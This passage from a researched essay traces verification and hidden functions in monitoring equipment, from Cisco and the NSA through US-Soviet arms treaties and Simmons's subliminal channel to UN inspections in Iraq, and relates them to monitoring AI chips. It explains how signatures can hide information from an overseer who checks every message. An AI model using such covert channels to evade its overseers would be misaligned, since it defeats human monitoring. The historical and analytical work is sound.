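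The explanation fits China better. Cisco's sales there fell 23% in the quarter from late April to late July 2014, when Greenwald's book came out, and its executives blamed the NSA disclosures in part, as Business Insider's *Everything Cisco Is Saying About Emerging Markets Is Depressing* reported. The loss was small for a company of Cisco's size and did not last. By November 2015 Chinese orders were up 40% on the year before, though China still accounted for only 4% of the business (Vanian (2015), in *Cisco Feels the Pain of a Weakened China Economy*). Cisco had by then formed a partnership with the Chinese server maker Inspur and promised to invest $10 billion in the country. It therefore recovered partly by making a political concession, which the order figures do not measure.

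### China's procurement lists and the cloud forecasts

In February 2015 Reuters compared several years of the list China's central ministries use for routine purchases. Cisco had 60 products on it in 2012 and none by late 2014. Apple, the security firm McAfee and the software company Citrix also lost their places. The number of approved foreign brands fell by a third, while the list grew by more than 2,000 products, nearly all Chinese, according to Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015).

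Chinese and Western observers disagreed about the reason. Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said the Snowden affair had become a real concern for top leaders. An executive at a Western technology company called security a pretext for building up Chinese industry. Both could be right, but the pattern does not look like a response to interdiction in particular, because Dell and Hewlett-Packard stayed on the list even though Der Spiegel had named Dell's products too (reposted in midtownblogger (2015), *China moves against major US tech firms*).

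The list also matters less than the headlines implied, because it does not bind local governments, state-owned companies or the armed forces, and does not record how much anyone bought. Cisco said it could still sell to every kind of Chinese customer, according to International Business Times' *China Bans Apple, Cisco Systems From Government Use*. Six months earlier, reports of a Chinese ban on Apple products were discredited when the procurement centre denied them, according to Fortune's *Anatomy of a rumor* (2014).

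The largest loss estimates in the debate concern cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power and storage from companies such as Amazon. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2013 that American providers could lose between $22 billion and $35 billion over three years. James Staten of the research firm Forrester replied that the cost to the industry might reach $180 billion. Both forecasts depended on assumptions about how many customers would leave. Castro and Staten were reacting to reports that the NSA obtained data from American internet companies, before the interception of parcels became public, so none of the losses they projected can be attributed to interdiction.

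Schneier thought in March 2015 that people had not begun to understand the long-term damage to the American technology industry. He may be right, since these figures would not include a ministry that quietly chose another supplier ten years later. But the measurable losses are modest and have several causes. As with Crypto AG, many customers kept buying equipment they had reason to doubt.

### The United Nations norm on hidden functions

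In 2015 a group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace (UN, 2015). One norm, in paragraph 13(i) of the group's report, is directly relevant to interdiction. It asks states to take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain, so that buyers of computer and communications equipment can trust what they receive, and to seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions" (reprinted in ICT4Peace, 2021).

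The norm does not define "harmful", so an intelligence agency could argue that a function that only copies data is not harmful. The United States had itself been promoting some of the UN report's norms, as Grigsby observed in *The 2015 GGE Report*, and it probably did not think it was giving up a productive source of intelligence. A second UN expert group reduced this ambiguity in 2021 by suggesting that states prohibit harmful hidden functions that may compromise the confidentiality of systems, which on a plain reading includes spying.

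No international body checks whether states observe the norm, and a state that violates it has good reason to hide it. The NSA has not announced that it stopped intercepting shipments. The known breaches involve other countries. In April 2021 the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for hidden code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the code, but the intruders exploited only a small fraction of them. In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Israel had hidden explosives in them and arranged their sale to the armed group Hezbollah, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged the operation two months later. Russia and Israel both had experts on the group that agreed the norm in 2015.

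## US and Soviet nuclear treaties: secret satellites and agreed inspections

On 26 May 1972 in Moscow, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements capping nuclear missiles and the defences against them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences, and the Interim Agreement, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), capped offensive missiles. Neither side gained the right to send inspectors. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the Soviets rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Each government instead monitored the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, whose capabilities it kept secret. Partly secret monitoring therefore supported a treaty between enemies, which Crypto AG's machines and the NSA's altered routers could not have done.

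### Satellites under treaty protection

Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) committed each party to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal". Each also promised "not to interfere with" the other's means, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Article V of the Interim Agreement, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, contains the same two promises.

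The ABM Treaty did not define "national technical means." The United States first publicly admitted that it photographed other countries from space in October 1978, when President Carter said so, six years after it had negotiated legal protection for the satellites. The treaty's ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing practices for building or overhauling weapons, so a factory that had always assembled missiles under a roof could continue to do so.

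Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which either side could raise ambiguous events and volunteer information about its own conduct. The commission also considered unintended interference with the other side's monitoring.

Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting such monitoring. The precedent still held in negotiations for the New START treaty of 2010. According to Baker, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team, recalled non-interference as one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement.

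The secrecy was tolerable largely because the satellites observed from outside, so neither military had to wonder whether its own equipment still worked as designed. Both states had satellites, and each protected its own by leaving the other's alone. Both also knew the monitoring was happening, because the treaty acknowledged it. Each side kept secret how much its satellites could see, which may have helped deter cheating, since a violator could not be sure it had hidden the violation well enough.

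The evidence also had to convince only the government that collected it. If American satellites had found an illegal missile site, Washington could have complained in the commission, expanded its own forces or left the treaty on six months' notice. Persuading other countries would have been harder because, as Baker notes, satellite images can be ambiguous.

Satellite monitoring also suited only some kinds of limits. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways to verify agreements without access to the other side's territory. Satellites could count silos but could not show what was inside a missile, which mattered more once the negotiators turned from the number of weapons to their quality.

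### The quarrel over encrypted telemetry

A missile on a test flight radios performance data, called telemetry, to the ground over 40 to 60 channels. Each superpower intercepted the other's telemetry, and for Washington it was one of the few detailed sources on Soviet weapons. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union encoded some of the channels. The Americans wanted to restrict this in SALT II, the next treaty, but their ability to intercept the signals was so sensitive that for several years they could not mention telemetry at the negotiating table, according to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Instead, they pressed for general limits on "deliberate concealment" until a Soviet negotiator used the word "telemetry".

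The Soviet Union maintained that telemetry had nothing to do with verification. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva in December 1978 to settle the matter. In *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, Vance (1978) reported on 22 December that they were close to agreeing a ban on withholding telemetry where this impeded verification, but that Gromyko had still not admitted that it ever could. The next day Vance told Gromyko that Soviet practice in a test on 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. According to Vance's *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Gromyko "did not contradict" him.

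On 21 December, while they were meeting, the Soviet Union had tested its largest missile, the SS-18, and encoded the data. The New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979) reported that the Carter administration then told Moscow that a test like it would violate the new clause. Moscow had not replied by the end of January. Officials in Washington disagreed about how much the data mattered, and some accused the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, of exaggerating its importance.

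Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. The text, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II*, lets each side encrypt telemetry except when withholding it "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty", but does not identify the data that verification requires. A detailed list would have told Moscow what American listening posts could receive and what analysts learned from it, so Washington had an obvious reason to avoid one. American negotiators conceded that applying the clause would be a "judgment call". In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an officer who had turned against the treaty called it a "Catch 22" because, in his view, the Soviets promised not to encrypt anything relevant to its provisions and then kept out the provisions the Americans wanted.

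The weakness of the clause became clear with the SS-25 missile, which the Soviet Union began testing in early 1983. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already declared the SS-24 as its one. It described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The treaty allowed this if the new missile's length, diameter, launch weight and throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) differed from the old one's by no more than 5%. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50% above the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's.

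The Soviets would not publish the specifications. The American estimate rested on observed flights and intercepted telemetry, which the Soviets had encrypted more heavily on the SS-25 than on any other missile. Washington could hardly publish its calculations without revealing what it had intercepted. Reagan faced the same disclosure dilemma over Libya in 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he cited the SS-25 and the encryption when he abandoned the treaty's limits that year.

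The Senate's failure to ratify SALT II also contributed to the breakdown. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, believed that the Soviets increased their encryption around 1981 because Washington had made clear that it would never ratify. A better clause on encryption might therefore not have saved the treaty.

According to Baker, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, banned encrypting or jamming test data, or otherwise denying access to it, with 11 exceptions allowed a year. The two sides also gave each other the data. Because both were entitled to it, neither had to reveal what it could intercept.

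### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

By 1991, US and Soviet inspectors had been living beside missile factories in each other's countries for three years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect on 1 June 1988, banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A factory at Votkinsk in Russia had assembled the banned SS-20 and also assembled the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The missiles left the plant in closed railcars, so satellites could not tell one kind from the other.

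American inspectors therefore watched the factory gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made parts for a banned American missile. Large cargo had to leave through a few agreed exits. Each side stationed about 30 people, who worked day and night, patrolling the fence and measuring any cargo large enough to hold a banned missile or missile stage. They did not enter the factory.

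The hosts also watched the inspectors closely. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who arrived at Votkinsk in 1991, wrote that the inspectors lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask permission a day ahead to go anywhere else. Her letter appears in a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. American officials examined the Soviets' prefabricated monitoring buildings at the airport before letting them through to Magna.

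For railcars carrying the longest missiles, the Americans relied on CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage to distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25. Soviet officials first had to approve the technical documents, equipment and operating procedures. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum covering almost every detail of monitoring at the gates, and by January 1990 the Americans considered the machine ready.

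The Soviets did not. In late February they raised questions about X-ray safety, joint operation and storing images on magnetic tape. The history gives no reason for the worry about tape, but recorded images of the inside of a missile the treaty allowed the Soviets to build would have been valuable to American weapons designers.

On 1 March, when a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate, the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to X-ray it. The Soviets refused. By agreement, the railcar stayed in a building inside the American compound, under constant observation, until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced they were taking it away. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had the railcar photographed and asked the Soviets to open the missile's canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that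 day without being X-rayed.

The US secretary of state, James A. Baker III, protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the memorandum. CargoScan was scanning railcars by the end of March. Lifflander (2015), writing in The Moscow Times, called the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

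The quarrel lasted about a month, while the one over telemetry lasted more than a decade. Goodwill was greater in 1990 and the issue was smaller, but it also helped that the negotiators could discuss the machine, including its tapes and safety rules. The Americans could photograph a refusal and protest the same week because they had no intelligence source to protect.

### Letting the host take the detector apart

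When inspectors bring an instrument into a weapons site, the host wants assurance that it collects only the agreed information, which specialists call certification. The inspectors want assurance that its readings are accurate after the host has had a chance to tamper with it, which is called authentication. Each side would feel safest being the last to handle the device.

START handled this with a sequence of checks, which the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out for the neutron detectors that inspectors used on cruise missiles. The inspecting side first gave the host one example of every item, except a small radioactive test source, to buy or examine. The host had 30 days to accept or refuse it. When working sets arrived in the country, the host had five days to examine them and could partly dismantle them if inspectors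 were present and nothing was damaged.

To check that the detectors still worked, the inspectors placed the test source, whose strength both sides knew, against each one and accepted it if its sensitivity was within 15% of the value recorded in the laboratory. The sets stayed in the host country in the inspectors' own tamper-proof containers. When an inspection team landed, it examined the containers, chose one set and tested it again.

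At the site, the host's escort operated the detector while the inspectors watched and chose up to four points to measure on the missile or its container. The escort first took two readings at least ten metres away and averaged them to get the background level, B. The threshold was B + 4√B, rounded up to a whole number, so a background of 100 counts gave a threshold of 140. Radiation counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average, so an ordinary object would very rarely exceed the threshold by chance. If no point exceeded it, the inspection of that missile ended. A higher reading allowed a further inspection, but did not prove that the missile was nuclear.

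A neutron count reveals very little about how a warhead is built, so the host could let inspectors see it. The neutron detector was also simple enough for both sides to understand completely. The list of approved equipment specified even the flashlights and pocket calculators by model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, New START negotiators agreed that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape".

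New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* also let the host, rather than the inspectors, supply the detector if both sides agreed. The inspectors could then buy or examine a sample, partly dismantle each set and lock it up under their own seals. The host used the detector to show that an object was non-nuclear, as it had declared.

The host always supplied the satellite receivers used to confirm a silo's position. The two sides tested them together at two known locations, one chosen by each, and the inspectors then sealed them in a container, which the host kept until arrival at the silo. If the seal was broken, the inspectors recorded it and the inspection went ahead. Tampering was still possible, but the inspectors would probably notice it and have a written record.

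### Instruments that show only a yes or a no

Inspectors still could not examine the warheads themselves. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host may cover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, as long as inspectors can count them. Counting is enough to check a limit on deployed weapons, but a treaty to dismantle warheads would need more, because a state could present a dummy for destruction and keep the real one. Detailed gamma-ray measurements could expose a dummy, though they would also reveal design secrets of real warheads.

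The usual solution is an information barrier, a closed box containing a detector and a computer. The computer compares the detector's measurement with agreed limits and shows whether it falls within them, usually with a green or red light, without revealing the measurement itself.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, worked on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in secret shapes. The project was called the Trilateral Initiative. A device was to check that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium was weapons-grade and that there was more than an agreed minimum. The partners drafted a model agreement, but neither state brought such an agreement into force. A Russian laboratory at Sarov later built a prototype of the device and demonstrated it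 to American scientists in 2009.

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to test whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another country had dismantled a warhead. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009 they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium, so the exercise put no real weapons secrets at risk. Scientists from both countries had jointly designed the information barrier, which used a light to show only whether the expected material was present.

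Joint design helps the host most, because its engineers know what the box can store or transmit. The inspectors see only a light, and a box rigged to show green every time would look just like a working one. They can test it on samples that should turn the light red, but passing the test does not prove that the box will behave the same way an hour later beside the warhead. They also cannot take it home afterwards to examine it, because it may still hold secret measurements.

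One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors pick at random which to use and which to take apart. This works only if the inspectors can tell that the boxes are identical, so designers of information barriers have good reason to use the simplest electronics they can. No one has tried either project on a real warhead under a treaty.

### What survives New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that no legally binding limits on the American and Russian arsenals remained and that the two governments were not negotiating new ones. President Donald Trump called for a "modernized" treaty instead of an extension. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* mentioned a press report that both sides might keep observing the old limits, with no indication of whether they would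 verify this. The United States had left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The treaties restricting nuclear tests remain, but they rely on sensors that detect explosions and do not limit the size of a state's arsenal.

Inspections under New START stopped well before the treaty expired. The two countries made 18 visits a year until the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them. Russia blocked inspections from resuming in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The satellites are still flying, although the treaty's promises not to interfere with them have lapsed. Either government could end inspections by refusing entry, but stopping a satellite would mean attacking or jamming it.

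Remote monitoring did not replace what the inspectors had provided. The INF Treaty's monitoring of factory gates ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it was again reluctant to show its evidence and did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Russia denied the charge throughout. NATO's members endorsed the accusation in December 2018, more than four years after Washington first made it.

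Baker judges the record favourably overall, finding no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, including those of INF, START and New START. These systems detected the few known serious violations. The record can't include violations that nobody discovered, however, and inspectors under these treaties visited only declared sites, so detecting secret ones depended on satellites and spies. Weaker systems did fail, most seriously in Iraq before 1991.

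For AI, he proposes starting with a limited scheme that governments could expand, just as the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He also wants inspection methods that protect the chip owner's data to be developed before they are needed. The nuclear precedent is encouraging about access, since both superpowers disclosed the locations of their missile bases and let foreign officers onto them. It is less encouraging about equipment. Soviet engineers could take an American neutron detector apart and know what it did, and the Americans could prove with a test source that it still worked, but no one can yet do either for an advanced AI chip.

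## Test-ban sensors and the discovery of a hidden channel

When inspectors took a neutron detector to a Soviet missile under START, people from both sides were present. A ban on all nuclear tests would need instruments that ran unattended for years on the other side's territory, because a small underground explosion can be hard to distinguish from an earthquake at a distance. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had worked on such instruments since the 1960s. According to *Sandia's FACT Site*, its staff developed an Unmanned Seismic Observatory that could detect tampering. Advances in satellite communications made the National Seismic Station possible in 1978, and Sandia set up a test network in 1981 and 1982 to assess the equipment's long-term performance. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a complete test ban in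 1978, but the talks ended in 1980 without a treaty.

Protecting the sensor itself was fairly easy. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering* by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes putting seismometers in a steel tube, lowering it into a drill hole and burying it in concrete. The seismometers would probably detect any attempt to dig up the tube, and random inspections would provide a second check.

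The readings still had to leave the country where the station stood, called the host. The receiving country, called the monitor, feared that the host would replace the record of an explosion with the record of a quiet day. The host feared that the station would send out more than seismic readings. *The technology of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that arms control uses exactly the same instruments as intelligence gathering. This was the old Soviet objection to inspections, which SIPRI summarises as a belief that verification without disarmament was "tantamount to espionage".

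### Who holds the key

A monitor can recognise a genuine message only if it contains something that a forger could not supply. Gustavus Simmons, the Sandia mathematician who did the most to work out this problem in public, gave an example in which the sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts the result. The receiver decrypts it and checks for the zeros. A forger who does not know the key and sends random bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing all 16 zeros after decryption, and each additional zero halves that chance.

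If only the sensor and the monitor know the key, the monitor can trust the readings, but the host must trust that the unreadable stream of digits leaving its territory is seismic data. If the host also had the key, it could read the data, but the monitor could no longer trust the readings. A conventional cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so the host could encrypt false readings, including zeros.

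One compromise was for the monitor to hand over each key just after the sensor had used it. The host could then decrypt its copy of the last message and confirm that it contained only what the two sides had agreed, while the sensor moved on to a new key. But the host would discover any cheating only after the information had been sent. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) judged that this might be an unacceptable risk when messages were very long. Seismic messages were long, and Anderson's chapter puts the flow at roughly 100 million bits a day. Sharing the key also meant that either government could have written the message, so the monitor could not use it to convince a third country that the host had tested a bomb.

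Public-key cryptography, which the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, removed the delay. It uses a pair of keys, and a person who knows one cannot in practice work out the other. The sensor would encrypt with a secret key, and the host would have the matching key, which could only decrypt. The host could then read every message before passing it on, but could not forge one. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, Omura's 1990 survey, lists test-ban detectors among the uses of this technique, alongside electronic mail and counterfeit-proof currency.

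That left the question of who held the secret key. A government embarrassed by a signed message could claim that the official who held the key had defected and that the message was a forgery. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the package therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever had them. The two sides would also argue over who should build the package, since each would suspect that the other's equipment had hidden functions. The proposed solution, as with information barriers, was for one side to build several packages and the other to choose some to take apart.

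### Counting missiles without finding them

Sealed sensors and public-key messages also seemed to suit the harder task of letting the Soviet Union count American missiles without learning where they were. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way to do this in 1978 for Minuteman long-range missiles in a field of 1,000 silos. Retellings of Simmons's account put the number of missiles at 100. Under the plan, which the press called the missile shell game, trucks would drive from silo to silo carrying either a missile or a dummy load. To be sure of destroying the 100 missiles, a Soviet first strike would have had to hit all 1,000 silos.

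Spot checks would not have been enough to verify the limit. Inspectors who opened 20 silos at random would expect to find two missiles if the United States had kept to 100 and three if it had 150, which is too small a difference for any government to base an accusation on.

Klaus Schmeh, who writes about the history of codes, described the proposed alternative on ScienceBlogs in *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). The defence contractor TRW worked with the NSA to design a sealed unit for each silo, containing missile sensors, a transmitter and an encryption module. The Soviets would build the encryption module so that the Americans could not forge its answers. Moscow would query all 1,000 units, and no more than 100 should report a missile. Each unit would answer yes or no, with a digital signature to prove that the answer was genuine. The Americans would relay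 the answers and could read every one.

The experts had already approved the scheme when it reached Sandia, which was helping with the hardware. Simmons, who had not helped design the encryption, quickly saw a flaw. If the Soviets chose a suitable method for their module, its signatures could carry extra information hidden from the Americans. An American official would check a message, find the agreed yes or no, and send it on to Moscow, where the Soviets would read the hidden information. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He wrote that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

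A unit could have revealed its silo with only ten extra binary digits, or bits, which have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to give every silo its own number. Simmons recalled that the earliest channels could carry only a couple of bits, so a unit might have needed about five answers to identify its silo. Moving the missiles by truck would not have hidden them again, because the sensors stayed in place. Once Moscow had matched each unit to a silo, it could have used the honest answers to locate the missiles after every move. It could then have aimed at the 100 occupied silos instead of all 1,000, while the Americans believed the treaty was working as planned.

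Neither Schmeh's nor Anderson's retelling explains how a sealed unit would have determined which silo it was in, information the Americans intended to keep secret. The danger was serious enough to reject the design, but it's unclear how easily the Soviets could have exploited it.

### The prisoners' problem

The work on treaty verification was classified, so Simmons presented the problem to other researchers as a puzzle about a prison. He introduced it at a 1983 conference, whose proceedings published it as *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) called the puzzle a "ruse" to interest academics in a problem Simmons could not describe openly.

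In their telling, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. All their messages pass through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted, so they have to hide their plan inside messages that look innocent.

Under a treaty, the host is in the warden's position, and the sensor and the government that receives its readings are in the prisoners', even though that government may be trying to catch the host cheating. Like Willie, the host can read every message and stop any of them, but it wants them to get through because they are its evidence that it is complying. A host that shuts off a sensor on mere suspicion of a hidden message also looks as if it has something to hide, whereas a warden loses little by stopping the mail.

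The host also cannot settle its doubts by reading the messages more carefully, because a message with hidden information passes the same check as one without. An honest monitor likewise cannot use its messages to prove that it never hid information in them. The two governments could then end up in a dispute over a sensor that was never misused, with no evidence to resolve it.

### What rests on Simmons's account alone

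Much of the silo story comes from Simmons. He is the only source for the experts' approval of the scheme and for the NSA's reaction, which was that his method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. He is also the source for the claim that the government dropped the shell game because of its cost rather than the flaw he had found. Schmeh relied entirely on a chapter Simmons published in 1996, about 20 years after the events, and noted that Simmons no longer understood some of his own original notes. *Nuclear Command and Control* also takes the story from Simmons, so it does not independently confirm his account.

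The treaty background may contain a mistake. Simmons linked the scheme to SALT II, and in Schmeh's retelling the treaty limited the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles. One of Schmeh's readers objected that SALT II required no reduction in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh then suggested that Simmons might have confused the Minuteman with the MX, a newer missile. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes American studies of systems that would shuttle missiles among many launch sites. This supports the account of the shell game, but not that of the sensors.

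Simmons's 1985 paper is better evidence than his later recollections because he wrote it within a few years of the discovery. In it, he said he first conceived of the channel as a way of "cheating" in authentication schemes considered for treaty verification. He traced the problem to a test ban and did not mention silos.

The mathematics does not depend on his memory, because he published working examples that any cryptographer could check. Within weeks, another mathematician broke one of the signature methods he used in 1985, but he had also shown a channel in a second method. By 1998, he reported, the most popular signature schemes could conceal up to a couple of hundred bits, enough to number every silo in the field many times over in a single message.

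### Opening the design to both sides

The NSA may well have been right that a known channel was easy to close, but neither the designers nor the experts who approved their work had known about this one. A newcomer with access to the design found it. If the Soviets had brought a finished module and kept its method secret, the Americans could have examined only its messages, which would have looked correct.

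Researchers later looked for methods that rule out such channels from the start. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposed a practical system with a proof that it had no subliminal channel, and suggested using it for treaty verification and messages between banks. Anderson's chapter recommends signature methods that give the signer no choices. But a proof covers only the method, so the host would still have to take sample boxes apart to confirm that the sealed box used that method and nothing else.

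Simmons instead reduced how much each side had to trust. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) describes a system, developed over nearly two decades at Sandia, that links two or more authentication channels. Each party contributes its own channel and needs to trust only that one. No data are secret from anyone at any time. A forgery would go undetected only if all the parties colluded, and no party acting alone could undermine the others' confidence in the data. The system could also convince outsiders that the readings were genuine, which the method of revealing keys afterwards could not do.

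Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a suitable data-collecting system already existed and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data. A seismometer rigged to ignore certain tremors would send false readings that still passed authentication. The sensor would also need authentication and certification, as START's neutron detectors did.

The American weapons establishment became more open about such work. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that from the early 1980s researchers published results on authentication codes and subliminal channels at scientific conferences. It adds that the benefits of public review have since outweighed the advantage an opponent gains from knowing broadly how a system works.

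The Soviet module would have been a declared device in almost every respect. The Americans would have known it existed, installed it themselves and read each message it sent. They could still have missed its second function, because the Soviets alone chose how the module produced its signatures. A declared monitor can therefore do more than its owner declared, so both sides need to be able to examine its design. Some proposals for monitoring AI chips provide for joint inspection for this reason.

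## Inspections in Iraq and Iran: espionage and the suspicion of it

The Soviet module was never built, so nobody learned how a government would react to finding a second function in a monitor it had agreed to. The closest real case is Iraq, where American technicians reportedly hid antennas in equipment that United Nations (UN) weapons inspectors used in the 1990s. In 2021 Iran suggested that saboteurs had exploited UN cameras in one of its workshops, but published no proof. Inspectors lost access in both countries, though both governments also had other reasons to keep them out.

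### Why the inspectors in Iraq needed intelligence

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and supervise their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq accepted the terms as part of the ceasefire, and economic sanctions were to stay in place until it complied.

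UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by national governments, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000). It also depended on governments for intelligence. Its first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, wrote in a 2002 Carnegie Endowment report that more than 30 governments supplied some, though fewer than five did so regularly. American U-2 spy planes photographed Iraq on UNSCOM's behalf in openly declared flights. The planes carried UN markings, and Iraq received 24 hours' notice of where each would enter and leave its airspace.

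Iraq hid much of what it had promised to declare. In 1991 the American inspector David Kay chased a truck carrying nuclear weapons material through Baghdad, and Iraq concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that UN officials suspected Iraqis assigned to the UN of warning Baghdad where the inspectors would go next. So from 1996 UNSCOM also listened to Iraqi communications for signs that someone was moving equipment to avoid inspection.

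### What Washington admitted and what it would not discuss

According to Lynch's sources, a special unit at UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters began in February 1996 to monitor the radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies of the security organisations that hid Iraq's weapons. The United States supplied commercial scanners, and British and Israeli analysts helped interpret what the inspectors heard. The same organisations protected President Saddam Hussein, so the unit also learned a great deal about his security. Scott Ritter, the former US Marine who led the unit, said it threw away anything that bore on Saddam's personal safety. UNSCOM's inspectors had signed contracts promising not to pass their findings to their own governments.

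In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed part of this. It said that it had installed equipment to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio transmissions, that UNSCOM had requested the help, and that UN resolutions called for it (Arms Control Association, *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*). Officials also acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence on Iraq from the inspectors, which they described as a byproduct of the mission (Lippman and Goshko 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

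Accounts differ on who controlled the system in its last months. Ritter said that in March 1998 Washington pressed Britain and Israel to stop supporting it, and that in April the United States took over with the approval of Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor. He said that by July the system was largely automatic and the Americans could listen from outside Iraq, and that they had given UNSCOM no briefings on the results by the time he resigned in August. Butler called the claim that he had handed such a function to the Americans "completely false."

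Other reports fell between the two. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*, wrote that the device sent intercepts by satellite to the NSA, which relayed some of them back to UNSCOM. The Arms Control Association cites a similar report that Washington gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the material relevant to weapons and kept the rest. Administration officials said they had obtained the extra material while helping UNSCOM, and they blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard both its weapons and its leader. Even if these milder accounts are right, UNSCOM did not see everything its own listening operation produced.

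The most serious allegation concerned UNSCOM's video cameras at Iraqi installations. In 1996 UNSCOM installed equipment to send their images to its Baghdad headquarters. On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported that the American technicians who installed and ran this equipment had hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. At least two more technicians on the camera system worked for the CIA, according to CBS News' summary of the story, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* pointed out that this operation differed from the one Washington had confirmed. UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it, and its purpose had nothing to do with banned weapons.

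No official publicly confirmed the story at the time. A White House spokesman, David Leavy, acknowledged gathering intelligence and said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed. Ekeus, Butler and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of such an operation. The story therefore rests on unnamed American officials and on documents that the newspaper described.

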